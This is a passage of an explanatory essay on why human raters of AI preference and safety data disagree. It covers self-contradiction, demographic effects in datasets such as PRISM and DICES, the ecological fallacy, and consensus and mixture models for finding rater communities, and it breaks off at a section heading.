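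The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a plausible reason for a preference. All 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category, as the rule almost guarantees. There may be more ordinary explanations. For example, several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might be a rater's way of declining to judge.

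None of the 18 cases about subjective questions, contested values or creative tasks counted as a non-attitude. This fits poorly with the broader argument of Ghafouri and colleagues, who worry most about judgments of value. Their evidence suggests that developers could avoid many non-attitudes by not asking people to rate greetings.

Scores also exaggerate how often raters contradict themselves on preference labels, because day-to-day changes in a rater's generosity cancel out in a forced choice. To measure how often choices change, researchers have to give raters the same comparisons more than once.

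### Similar prompts and different wording

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. On these three, 16.7% of the raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored two requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

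Raters gave the two reactor prompts average scores of 80 and 65, which suggests that many of them reacted to the wording in the same direction. They may have noticed a real difference, since only one of the prompts mentions ignoring alarms, and a single researcher decided that the two were equivalent. Another pair, about taking an app apart to find its security flaws, had nearly identical averages of 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. Their shifts must have gone in opposite directions and canceled out. Averaging many raters would remove this instability but preserve the shared reaction to the reactor prompts.

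Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also raises the average harm score, because raters in the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points higher than the others. If that is right, inconsistent raters make the combined verdict more permissive as well as adding random error.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by grouping the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and dividing the variance of a rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that rater judged. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent, and most raters averaged below 1. But a theme can contain both dangerous and harmless requests. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 100 gets a ratio of 0, while one who scores a worried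 parent's question differently from a request for methods gets a higher ratio. The measure may therefore partly reflect strictness, which would help explain why the "consistent" raters find more harm.

The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the details. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters remained, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11%, and only the combined count of 28 comes close to 18.6%. Removing a random half of the raters would presumably change some close verdicts too, but there is no such comparison. The simulation suggests that the choice of raters affects a noticeable minority of close cases, but how much of that is due to inconsistency is unclear.

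Better evidence wouldn't cost much to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, each at least 20 items after the original and preferably in another session. On a job with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful raters, because for a rater who is consistent 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of around 9 percentage points.

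### Consistent answers to different questions

Repeated ratings can't detect measurement non-invariance, in which the same criterion means different things to different raters. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about failing a driving test for the third time. Response A explains the most common reasons for failing, and response B offers sympathy and encouragement. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" chooses A. She chooses it again next month, when the responses appear in the opposite order, and when the form asks which one "assists the user effectively". On other prompts, she also prefers the more informative response. She passes every consistency test, and so does a colleague who reads "helpful" as "comforting" and always chooses B.

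The two raters may still want the same thing from a chatbot and differ only in how they read the form. A developer can check by asking about each quality separately. If both raters say that A is more informative and B more comforting, they see the responses alike, and the developer can then ask which quality matters more to this user. If they now agree, the word "helpful" caused the disagreement, and a clearer form would fix it. If they still disagree, they probably have different priorities. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria.

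The difference between a reading and a value won't always be clear. Someone may read "helpful" as "comforting" because they think people in trouble need comfort most. The check is still useful, because a developer needs to know whether a new definition would change the labels.

With larger numbers of raters, a developer could borrow a method from psychology called differential item functioning. Psychologists compare people from different groups who have similar overall test scores, and look for questions that the groups answer differently. The developer could compare groups of raters who agree on most pairs and check whether they disagree on pairs where the user is upset. This would show where a criterion may mean different things to different groups, but the developer has to choose the groups first.

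## How much demographic groups explain

A developer who suspects that "helpful" means different things to different groups could start by comparing raters by age, gender, country, education, religion and politics. In datasets that record such traits alongside people's preferences, groups differ somewhat on average, but people within a group also differ a great deal. In the most careful studies of these traits, however, raters labeled toxic or offensive language rather than choosing the better of two responses, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

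### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The 300-person British and American samples each roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to start six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant scored the answers on a slider. Researchers can turn these scores into preference labels by treating the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized training, still describes PRISM as one of the few datasets suited to such training.

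Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by how often each beat the others, then repeated the ranking for different groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa. These differences are large, but some may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to tell apart. A regional ranking is informative only if it differs from the overall one by more than a random sample of the same size would.

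Groups also talked about different things. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Of the links between traits and topics that Kirk and colleagues tested, 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. This makes the rankings harder to interpret, because a group may dislike a model only because the model is bad at that group's favorite subject. (Kirk and colleagues imagine men asking more about aliens and GPT-4 being poor on extraterrestrials.)

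Individual variation was large too. In the American sample, participants would choose even the most popular model over three others only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People also disagreed within clusters of nearly identical opening prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. But participants mostly wrote their own prompts and didn't necessarily see the same answers, so PRISM can't show how much of the variation comes from lasting personal taste. An earlier section also described signs that some of its raters contradict themselves.

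The choice of raters still made a difference. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people picking one model for everyone. Panels of American men tended to pick models that suited the American sample less well than the models representative panels picked. All-white panels picked models that suited the whole population slightly better than representative panels' picks did, but suited people who weren't white less well. So developers can't ignore group differences just because they are small compared with the differences within groups.

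Age may matter more than other traits. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares rankings based on people's choices between pairs of models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. People 55 and over also declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those under 35. However, ranks can exaggerate differences, because a small change in people's choices can move a model past several others that are almost equally popular.

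### One set of answers in five countries

To compare countries properly, researchers need to show everyone the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025; a different team from *Diverging Preferences*) did this with 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposing values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default response of a Llama model from Meta.

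Most of the prompts varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare national cultures. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, with secular and rational ones. The second contrasts an emphasis on economic and physical security with one on self-expression. Countries differ clearly on both in the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects like God and abortion. But when people chose among chatbot answers, the five countries differed little, and the variation was within each country. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

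The study probably overstates how much individuals differ in their values. Its main analysis leaves out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. An American who saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions would therefore have around three usable choices on each. With so few choices, about three-quarters of people would have landed on one side or the other of "balanced" even if everyone had picked at random among the remaining answers. The average score would also have been close to balanced, as it was in the study. Some of the apparent variety in values may therefore be occasion noise.

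Leaving out the default answer also hides a difference between countries. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The 26-point gap between the United States and India is larger than most effects in this literature. The gap may not reflect values, since Americans read the default answer in its original English and most of the others read a translation. Still, the finding that countries were alike applies only to the answers written to express particular values.

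Preference data can show a difference between groups only if the responses being compared differ in a way that matters to those groups. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that draws on faith and others a secular one, but if both responses are secular, the dataset can't show this. In a test of 21 models, a set of four responses generated in the usual way included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. A weak demographic effect in an ordinary preference dataset may therefore mean only that the responses were too similar.

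Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Raters gave reasons for 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM generally has one person per prompt. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Researchers can therefore compare groups on the same answers and follow individuals across many prompts. They would still need the same raters to repeat comparisons to remove occasion noise.

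### Judgments of safety and offensive language

DICES, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, falls between preference data and toxicity data. Its raters judged whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. In one part of the dataset, 123 people rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from rating different conversations. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report low agreement on DICES (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24) but only a weak link between ratings and demographic traits. When they predicted ratings from these traits, the largest coefficient was 0.56, for race. In four other datasets, on toxicity, offensiveness, politeness and communication between doctors and patients, the largest coefficient ranged from 1.35 to 2.53. The comparison is rough because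 the rating scales differ, but it shows that raters can disagree a lot about a chatbot without their ratings closely following age or race.

Raters' traits have a clearer effect on judgments of offensive language, particularly when the text is about a group. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that more conservative raters judged anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, and posts in African American English more toxic. Nitesh Goyal and colleagues reported the same year that raters from certain groups, such as LGBTQ people, tend to find attacks on their own group more toxic. According to the survey by Xu and Jurgens, moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background does. The evidence is mixed for less charged tasks. Laura Biester and colleagues, also in 2022, found no significant differences between men and women on four language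 tasks.

The same differences may not appear in preference labels. A rater who belongs to the group an insult targets has a personal stake in whether a company calls it toxic, but raters probably have no similar stake in a short poem about a goldfish. Preference data also contain prompts about religion and abortion, for which the comparison with offensive language is more reasonable.

### Which traits and words matter

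Most studies of harmful language examine either the raters or the text. In *Who and What?*, Maurer and colleagues examined both, using more than 205,000 labels by over 8,000 raters from four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language. They considered up to 19 rater traits and attitudes and more than 300 text features, from slurs to sentence length. They also tested pairs of traits, such as age and politics, and pairs that combined a trait with a text feature, such as age and the number of hateful words.

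Testing thousands of effects is bound to turn up some by chance, so Maurer and colleagues used a multilevel model that pulls small or uncertain effects strongly toward zero. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval (the range that contains the effect with 90% probability, according to the model) excluded zero. They list the surviving effects but don't report the share of variance that each explains.

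| Dataset | Traits or attitudes alone | Text features alone | Trait with text feature | Two traits or attitudes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| D3CODE (toxicity) | 1 in both halves of the raters | 0 | About 40% of surviving effects | 4 |
| CTDP (toxicity) | 2 in all three samples | 0 in two or more samples | 0 in two or more samples | 6 in two or more samples |

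No standard demographic trait holds up on its own in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech. The traits that do hold up on their own across the D3CODE halves and the CTDP samples aren't demographic. In D3CODE, it is how much a person cares about protecting others from harm. In CTDP, they are whether the rater is fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater thinks it should be removed. These two hardly explain a toxicity label, since someone who wants a comment removed has more or less said that it is toxic.

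Demographic traits matter more in combination. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower hate scores than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger ones. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite patterns and might find no effect. One surviving effect arose because Hindu raters, by chance, received more of the texts with misspellings and slang, which they tended to rate as not hateful.

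The absence of simple demographic effects is weaker evidence than the table suggests. In an appendix, Maurer and colleagues repeat an older analysis of POPQUORN, where 262 people supplied about 13,000 labels. The older analysis ignored which labels came from the same person. It found that raters aged 25 to 29 scored comments 0.30 points lower on a five-point scale than the comparison age group, with a standard error of only 0.04. Once the model accounted for how strict or lenient each rater generally was, the estimate was still 0.30, but the standard error rose to 0.16 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A few hundred raters are too few to measure such a difference well, however many labels each of them supplies.

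Demographic effects that survive in one rater pool may also fail to appear in another. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE raters into two halves with similar traits, and only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. A company that finds a demographic pattern in its own pool has good reason to check it with new raters before building it into a reward model.

### Predicting one person's labels

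If raters' traits affect their labels, a model given those traits should predict the labels better. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on about 112,000 toxicity labels by 5,002 people. Their basic model learned each rater's habits from that person's own labels, an average of 22 each. They then added a component shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups at random.

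The model given real groups predicted labels no better than the model given shuffled ones. For women, the accuracy score (out of 100, with toxic and non-toxic labels counting equally) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order. None of the differences in the study was statistically significant. But all three models had already seen examples of each rater's labels, so the experiment shows only that traits add little when a person's own labels are available. It does not show that traits are useless when nothing else is known about the person.

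*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) addressed that gap with five sets of labels, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and, from DICES, chatbot safety. They trained a Llama model, with the kind of output that reward models use, to predict each rater's label. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with the rater's ID number, or the text with both. For raters seen in training, the demographic traits improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID number made no substantial difference.

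Traits brought almost no improvement for new raters, although the same traits had helped with familiar ones. This is because a full set of traits can identify a single person. If a pool contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn her habits from that description without learning anything about Hispanic women. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who shared a common one. Nearly all the improvement was for the unique raters.

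Other researchers have had more success with traits. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found traits more useful than raters' identifying numbers. Xu, Derricks and colleagues built a model that sends each judgment to specialized subnetworks, depending partly on the rater's traits. It had lower errors than its competitors in every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset, and also did well on offensiveness. The model also learns a separate profile for each rater, so its results don't show how much the traits contribute. On DICES, where traits mattered little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better than theirs.

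### How groups can differ when most people overlap

Demographic groups differ in their average judgments, but knowing a rater's group barely helps to predict that rater's labels. These two facts can seem contradictory if we draw conclusions about individuals from averages for their group, a mistake called the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson described in 1950. For instance, white raters may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, but this doesn't mean that any particular white rater will.

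Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger raters compare many pairs of rhymed and unrhymed poems. The older raters choose the rhymed poem 60% of the time on average, and the younger raters 50%. Within each group, individuals' rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The difference between the averages is more than ten times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

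Yet the two age groups overlap by about 80% in how often they choose rhyme. Around 31% of the older raters choose it less often than the average younger rater does. If we pick one person from each group at random, there is only a 64% chance that the older one chooses rhyme more often. Age accounts for about 6% of the variance in people's rates, and the rest is variation within age groups.

Suppose a developer has to predict single choices. Without knowing anyone's age, the best strategy is always to guess the rhymed poem, which is right 55% of the time. Knowing a rater's age doesn't improve accuracy, because older raters also favor rhyme and younger raters choose it exactly half the time. But if the developer uses each rater's past labels to guess the kind of poem that person usually prefers, accuracy rises to about 67%.

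The difference between the averages can still help the developer decide whom to recruit, even though it doesn't predict what a particular rater will choose. If the younger raters left the pool, the share of labels favoring rhyme would rise from 55% to 60%, and a reward model trained on those labels would favor rhyme more. This is why the makeup of a panel could matter in PRISM even though people in the same group often disagreed.

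The claim that past labels are more useful than traits comes mainly from ratings of toxicity and similar qualities. A model can predict those ratings much better by learning who is strict and who is lenient, but this matters little in a forced choice, so the advantage of past labels may be smaller for preferences. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments of Orlikowski and colleagues on Community Alignment, which has enough choices per person.

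### What this means for interpretive communities

Weak demographic effects are consistent with Fish's account, given how he defined communities, but they make it unlikely that a company can find those communities by sorting raters by age and gender. Education sounds closest to what he had in mind, but these datasets usually record it as a person's highest degree, so a chemist and a literary critic with doctorates would be in the same category.

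The success of rater ID numbers in predicting ratings also doesn't support Holland's view that each reader responds in a personal style. Suppose fifty raters have worked as copy editors and learned to prefer short answers. A model given only their ID numbers would learn this preference as fifty separate habits, and a form covering age, gender, race and education wouldn't record that they had all been copy editors. The prediction studies can't distinguish a personal difference from a group difference if nobody has recorded the group.

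The combinations of traits and wording in *Who and What?* are closer to what Fish describes, because in them groups respond differently to the same words. Older raters may have learned to treat a hateful word as decisive, while younger ones may have learned to look at how the writer uses it. But the data would look the same if both groups read the comment alike and older raters disliked such words more.

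A 2019 study by Desmond Patton and colleagues, which Xu and Jurgens cite, compares people by what they know rather than by standard demographic traits. It found that members of a community labeled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The members had presumably learned from experience what such phrases mean to the people who use them. Fish's account predicts this kind of difference. This study, too, examined labels for language rather than preferences between chatbot answers. To test the idea on preference labels, a company would have to ask raters about their training and experience, or look for groups of raters who make similar choices regardless of their traits.

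## Finding communities in the labels themselves

Anthropologists who question people about an unfamiliar culture often get conflicting answers and have no answer key to check them against. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to infer both the correct answers and each respondent's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. The method, called cultural consensus theory, also tests whether the respondents share one set of beliefs. A developer could use it, or a method derived from it, to look for interpretive communities without recording raters' age, gender or training. These methods can find groups that no questionnaire would have identified, but they can also report groups where none exist.

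### How agreement can replace an answer key

The theory relies on the idea that people who know a subject agree about it. Tennis players should mostly give the same answers to questions about tennis, while people who have never played will guess and disagree. Someone who often agrees with the others is therefore probably well informed.

Romney and colleagues tried this on trivia, where they could check the results. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false statements and put the replies in a table with a row for each student and a column for each statement. The theory makes three assumptions. First, each question has one correct answer for everyone in the culture. Second, people answer independently, so their answers match only because they know the same things or happen to guess alike. Third, each person has a fixed competence, D, which is the chance of knowing the answer to any question in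 the set, and guesses when they don't know.

The next step is to compare each pair of respondents. On a true-or-false question, two people are certain to match if both know the answer, and otherwise they match half the time. If M is the share of questions on which they match, then in the long run

2M − 1 = D₁ × D₂

The left side is their agreement corrected for guessing. It is 1 if they always match, 0 if they match as often as two people tossing coins, and −1 if they never match. Two of the students matched on 34 of the 40 statements, or 85%, so their corrected agreement was 0.70.

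One pair's corrected agreement isn't enough to determine two competences, but four students form six pairs and have only four unknown competences. Factor analysis estimates the competences by finding the scores whose products come closest to reproducing the whole table of corrected agreements. These scores are called the table's first factor. When Romney and colleagues analyzed just four students, they estimated competences of 0.90 and 0.76 for the two who had matched on 34 statements. The product of these estimates is 0.68. The two students' actual test scores, also corrected for guessing, were both 0.80.

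The last step is a weighted vote on each question, in which a respondent with competence D has a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]. The vote of a student with a competence of 0.90 counts about twelve times as much as that of a student with 0.12. The four students split two against two on ten of the statements, so a majority vote couldn't have settled those. The weighted vote got seven of the ten right, and 37 of the 40 overall.

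With all 41 students, the estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the real scores, and the consensus was wrong about only one statement. The method recovers what a group believes, whether or not it is true, and most students believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus, when it was Kirk Douglas.

These results are meaningful only if the respondents share one set of answers. If they do, a single factor should explain nearly all the agreement among them, so Romney and colleagues require the first factor to be several times as large as the second and every respondent's competence to be positive. In the trivia test, the first factor was about five times as large as the second.

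They also reanalyzed a survey in which Weller had asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. The answers about which diseases were contagious passed easily. The first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second explained 8%. The answers about whether each disease needed a hot or cold remedy failed. The first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people who answered had negative scores. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

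Romney and colleagues restrict the theory to shared knowledge and say that preferences need other models. For preference labels, "competence" can only mean how close a rater's labels are to those of the rest of the pool. The test is still useful because it shows what the labels should look like if raters share one reading.

### Consensus analysis of the three pools

Suppose 100 raters from each of the three hypothetical pools judge the same long list of comparisons, and each pool splits 60–40 on every comparison. Raters in pool A answer at random, those in pool B belong to two opposed camps, and those in pool C have fixed but unrelated tastes.

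| | Pool A: fresh answers | Pool B: two camps | Pool C: fixed personal tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected agreement of two raters | 0.04 | 1 within a camp, −1 between camps | 0.04 |
| Estimated competence | 0.2 for everyone | 1 for one camp, −1 for the other | 0.2 for everyone |
| First factor much larger than the second | Yes, with enough comparisons | Yes, there is no second factor | Yes, with enough comparisons |
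| All competences positive | Yes | No | Yes |

A single set of scores reproduces pool B's table perfectly, so the first factor passes any test of relative size. Only the negative scores reveal the split, since nobody can know less than nothing. (Factor analysis doesn't determine which camp gets the minus sign.)

The same thing happens with real data. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) analyzed 19 US Senate votes from 2005 and 2006 that mattered to the AFL-CIO, the American labor federation. The first factor was 25 times as large as the second, but more than half of the senators had negative scores. Anyone who checked only the ratio would have concluded that Democrats and Republicans agreed about labor.

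Pools A and C pass both parts of the test. A competence of 0.2 describes pool A fairly well, because choosing the popular response 60% of the time is equivalent to knowing it 20% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise. The same figure is quite wrong for pool C, where nobody ever guesses. But when each rater answers each comparison only once, both pools produce the same kind of table.

The weighted vote would also be far too confident about pool C. When 60 raters choose one response and 40 choose the other, each with a competence of 0.2, the odds that the popular response is "correct" are 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1. Yet 40 people firmly prefer the other response. Romney and colleagues offer some protection against this by warning that the assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between respondents is much below 0.3. In all three pools it is 0.04 or less.

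As before, only repeated comparisons would distinguish pool A from pool C. Romney and colleagues describe how Boster led Aguaruna people in the Amazon through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. Those who agreed most with the others also gave the most consistent answers when tested again, as one would expect if agreement came from knowledge. In pool C, every rater would give the same answers the second time, even though they hardly agreed with each other.

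Two camps that disagree less often can pass every part of the test for a single culture. If the camps of 60 and 40 oppose each other on only a quarter of the comparisons, the first factor is a little over three times as large as the second, which just clears Mueller and Veinott's rule-of-thumb cut-off of three. Every competence is positive, at about 0.94 in the large camp and 0.77 in the small one. The result would look like a single culture in which 40 people are slightly less competent, even though those 40 follow a different rule perfectly. A stricter cut-off would catch this case but could still miss camps that disagree even less. If they opposed each other on 15% of comparisons, the ratio would be about six, higher than in the trivia test.

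The amount of data also affects the result. With 100 raters and 100 comparisons, chance alone would make the second factor in pools A and C roughly half as large as the first, and both pools would fail. With 1,000 comparisons, the second factor would be about a sixth as large as the first, and both would pass.

### Several answer keys

Later versions of the theory allow respondents to draw on different sets of answers. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, assign each respondent to one of several cultures, each with its own answer to every question. They prove that the correlation between two respondents is the product of three numbers. Two measure how closely each respondent follows their own culture's answers, and the third measures how similar the two cultures' answers are.

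In this formula, the similarity is zero if two cultures' answers are unrelated, and each culture then produces its own factor. Researchers can estimate the number of cultures in that case by counting the large factors. If the answers are exact opposites, as in pool B, the similarity is −1 and both cultures share one factor with mixed signs, so counting factors would give one culture too few.

Mueller and Veinott use a mixture model to look for groups directly. The program assigns people to groups at random and works out each group's typical answers. It then moves each person to the group whose typical answers best fit theirs, recalculates the typical answers, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The result can depend on the random start, so the program tries several. Mueller and Veinott choose the number of groups using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves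 with a closer fit and worsens with every extra number the model has to estimate.

They found four groups of senators without using party membership. One had 30 Democrats, two had only Republicans (39 and 15), and the fourth had 14 Democrats, an independent and one Republican. The method also found structure in the Guatemalan answers about hot and cold remedies that the original test had rejected. The best model had two groups, which gave much the same answers for 13 of the diseases and disagreed about the other 14. Two answer keys that match about half the time are unrelated, which would produce two factors of similar size, as Romney and colleagues had found.

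On the 14 disputed diseases, one group tended to recommend hot remedies for contagious illnesses and cold ones for the rest, while the other group did the reverse. The correlations with contagion were 0.79 and −0.85. The second correlation adds little to the first, because Mueller and Veinott selected the diseases on which the groups disagreed, so when one group recommended hot remedies, the other almost had to recommend cold ones. But the contagion ratings came from a separate question, which makes it more plausible that the groups followed different rules and not just different lists of answers.

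A developer could use a mixture model on preference labels by giving each group its own Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose one group chooses rhymed poems over unrhymed ones 80% of the time and another, equally large, does so 20% of the time. A rater who has chosen rhyme in seven comparisons out of ten is 256 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. If the groups' rates were 55% and 45%, a rater with the same record would be only about twice as likely to belong to the first. Such a model would find the two camps in hypothetical pool B, but it would fit pools A and C equally well with a single group that splits 60–40.

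The developer can also leave the number of groups open. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) applied a model of this kind to a 2021 survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about AI. They found four sets of consensus answers, held by 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One of the smaller groups was more positive than the others throughout, and another was more negative. The four groups may be real communities, but people whose views range smoothly from wary to enthusiastic could produce much the same result.

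### Language models as respondents

Researchers can also use cultural consensus theory to compare language models with people. For *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) asked ten older models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, to answer 146 questions from the World Values Survey as someone from each of ten countries would. They used six wordings of the request, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. Five of the countries, including Japan and Greece, counted as single-culture and the other five, including Malaysia and the United States, as multi-culture.

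Pothugunta and Lalor measured how often the models' consensus answer matched the human consensus, and how much more of the variance the first factor explained among models than among people.

| Topic | Matching answers, single-culture | Matching answers, multi-culture | Extra variance explained, single-culture | Extra variance explained, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.18 | +0.17 |
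| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.31 | −0.03 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but agreed with each other more closely. On science and technology, they also agreed more closely than people did, but often on a different answer. AI feedback therefore calls for caution, because close agreement among models may reflect tendencies they share rather than the views of the people they stand in for. After correction for testing 12 topics, the two types of country differed clearly only in the extra variance for well-being. The well-being questions are also odd to ask a language model, because they ask how often the respondent's family has gone without things like food, medicine or shelter.

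The study doesn't show whether a country has one culture or several, because Pothugunta and Lalor classified countries with an index of ethnic diversity instead of looking for groups in the answers. They also ignored the minus signs when they calculated competence. By their formula, everyone in pool B would have a perfect competence of 1, the first factor would explain all the variance, and the consensus would be the overall average of 0.2. The theory also assumes independent respondents, and six answers from the same model are hardly independent.

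### Raters who depart from their group

Computer scientists developed similar methods to clean up labels. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimates each item's true label along with each rater's error rates. In MACE, published in 2013, a rater either gives the true label or spams, which means ignoring the item and answering from habit. Both models allow only one true label per item, so in pool B, MACE would probably classify the smaller camp as spammers. The Dawid–Skene model could assign these raters error rates so high that each of their votes counts as evidence for the response they rejected.

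Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE by giving each group of raters its own truth. Their model describes how labels arise in four steps:

1. Each item receives a true label for each group, with all labels equally likely beforehand.
2. Each rater either attends to the item or ignores it. The chance of attending is the rater's competence.
3. A rater who attends gives the true label of their own group.
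4. A rater who ignores the item picks a label according to personal habit, such as a liking for the left-hand response.

The program estimates each group's true labels and each rater's competence from the labels the raters gave. If a group has no labels for an item, the program can estimate the group's view from other items on which the remaining groups gave similar answers.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They created 150 raters, split 80–20 between a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%. Each item received five labels, so a rater judged about 17 items on average. NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It also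 recovered most of the minority's true labels, while the single-truth models did worse as the groups disagreed on more items.

NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had few minority labels to work with. With five labels per item, about a third of the items would have none from the minority. In a second simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the raters. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels weren't enough. A developer who cares about a small group therefore has to make sure its members label enough of the items, because simply buying more labels is an expensive way to get theirs.

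Ivey and colleagues generated the simulated data from NUTMEG's own assumptions, so these simulations show that NUTMEG works when those assumptions are true. Every simulated rater belonged to a known group and had no tastes beyond the group's. In a footnote, Ivey and colleagues explain that "spam" covers any departure from the group's label, whatever the reason. A stable personal preference therefore lowers a rater's competence just as careless clicking does. If a developer treated pool C as one group, NUTMEG's best fit would describe every rater as ignoring the task 80% of the time, although none of them ever changes their mind.

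The groups also have to match the camps. Suppose the developer sorts pool B by age, and both camps are equally common in each age group. NUTMEG would give the same true labels to young and old raters, and 40% of the raters would appear to have almost no competence. This is a serious risk with preference labels, because demographic groups explain little of the disagreement.

Comparisons also vary in difficulty, which NUTMEG doesn't account for. If a group of careful raters splits 60–40 because two poems are almost equally good, the model still assigns the group one true label and counts the other choice against the 40% who made it. A rater who judges many close pairs may therefore look incompetent.

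The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped POPQUORN's raters by gender, age, race or education, and trained classifiers to predict the distribution of each group's politeness and offensiveness ratings. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on the raw labels, majority votes or MACE's labels. For offensiveness, the methods didn't differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups may not have differed systematically in how they rated offensiveness, which fits the weak demographic effects that Maurer and colleagues found in the same ratings.

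Ivey and colleagues propose grouping raters by their behavior instead, but they don't test this. If the developer forms the groups from the same labels that NUTMEG then analyzes, raters will seem competent because they have been grouped with people who agree with them. To avoid this circularity, which also affects Fish's theory, the developer has to form the groups from some of the labels and test them on others.

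### Groups or a sliding scale

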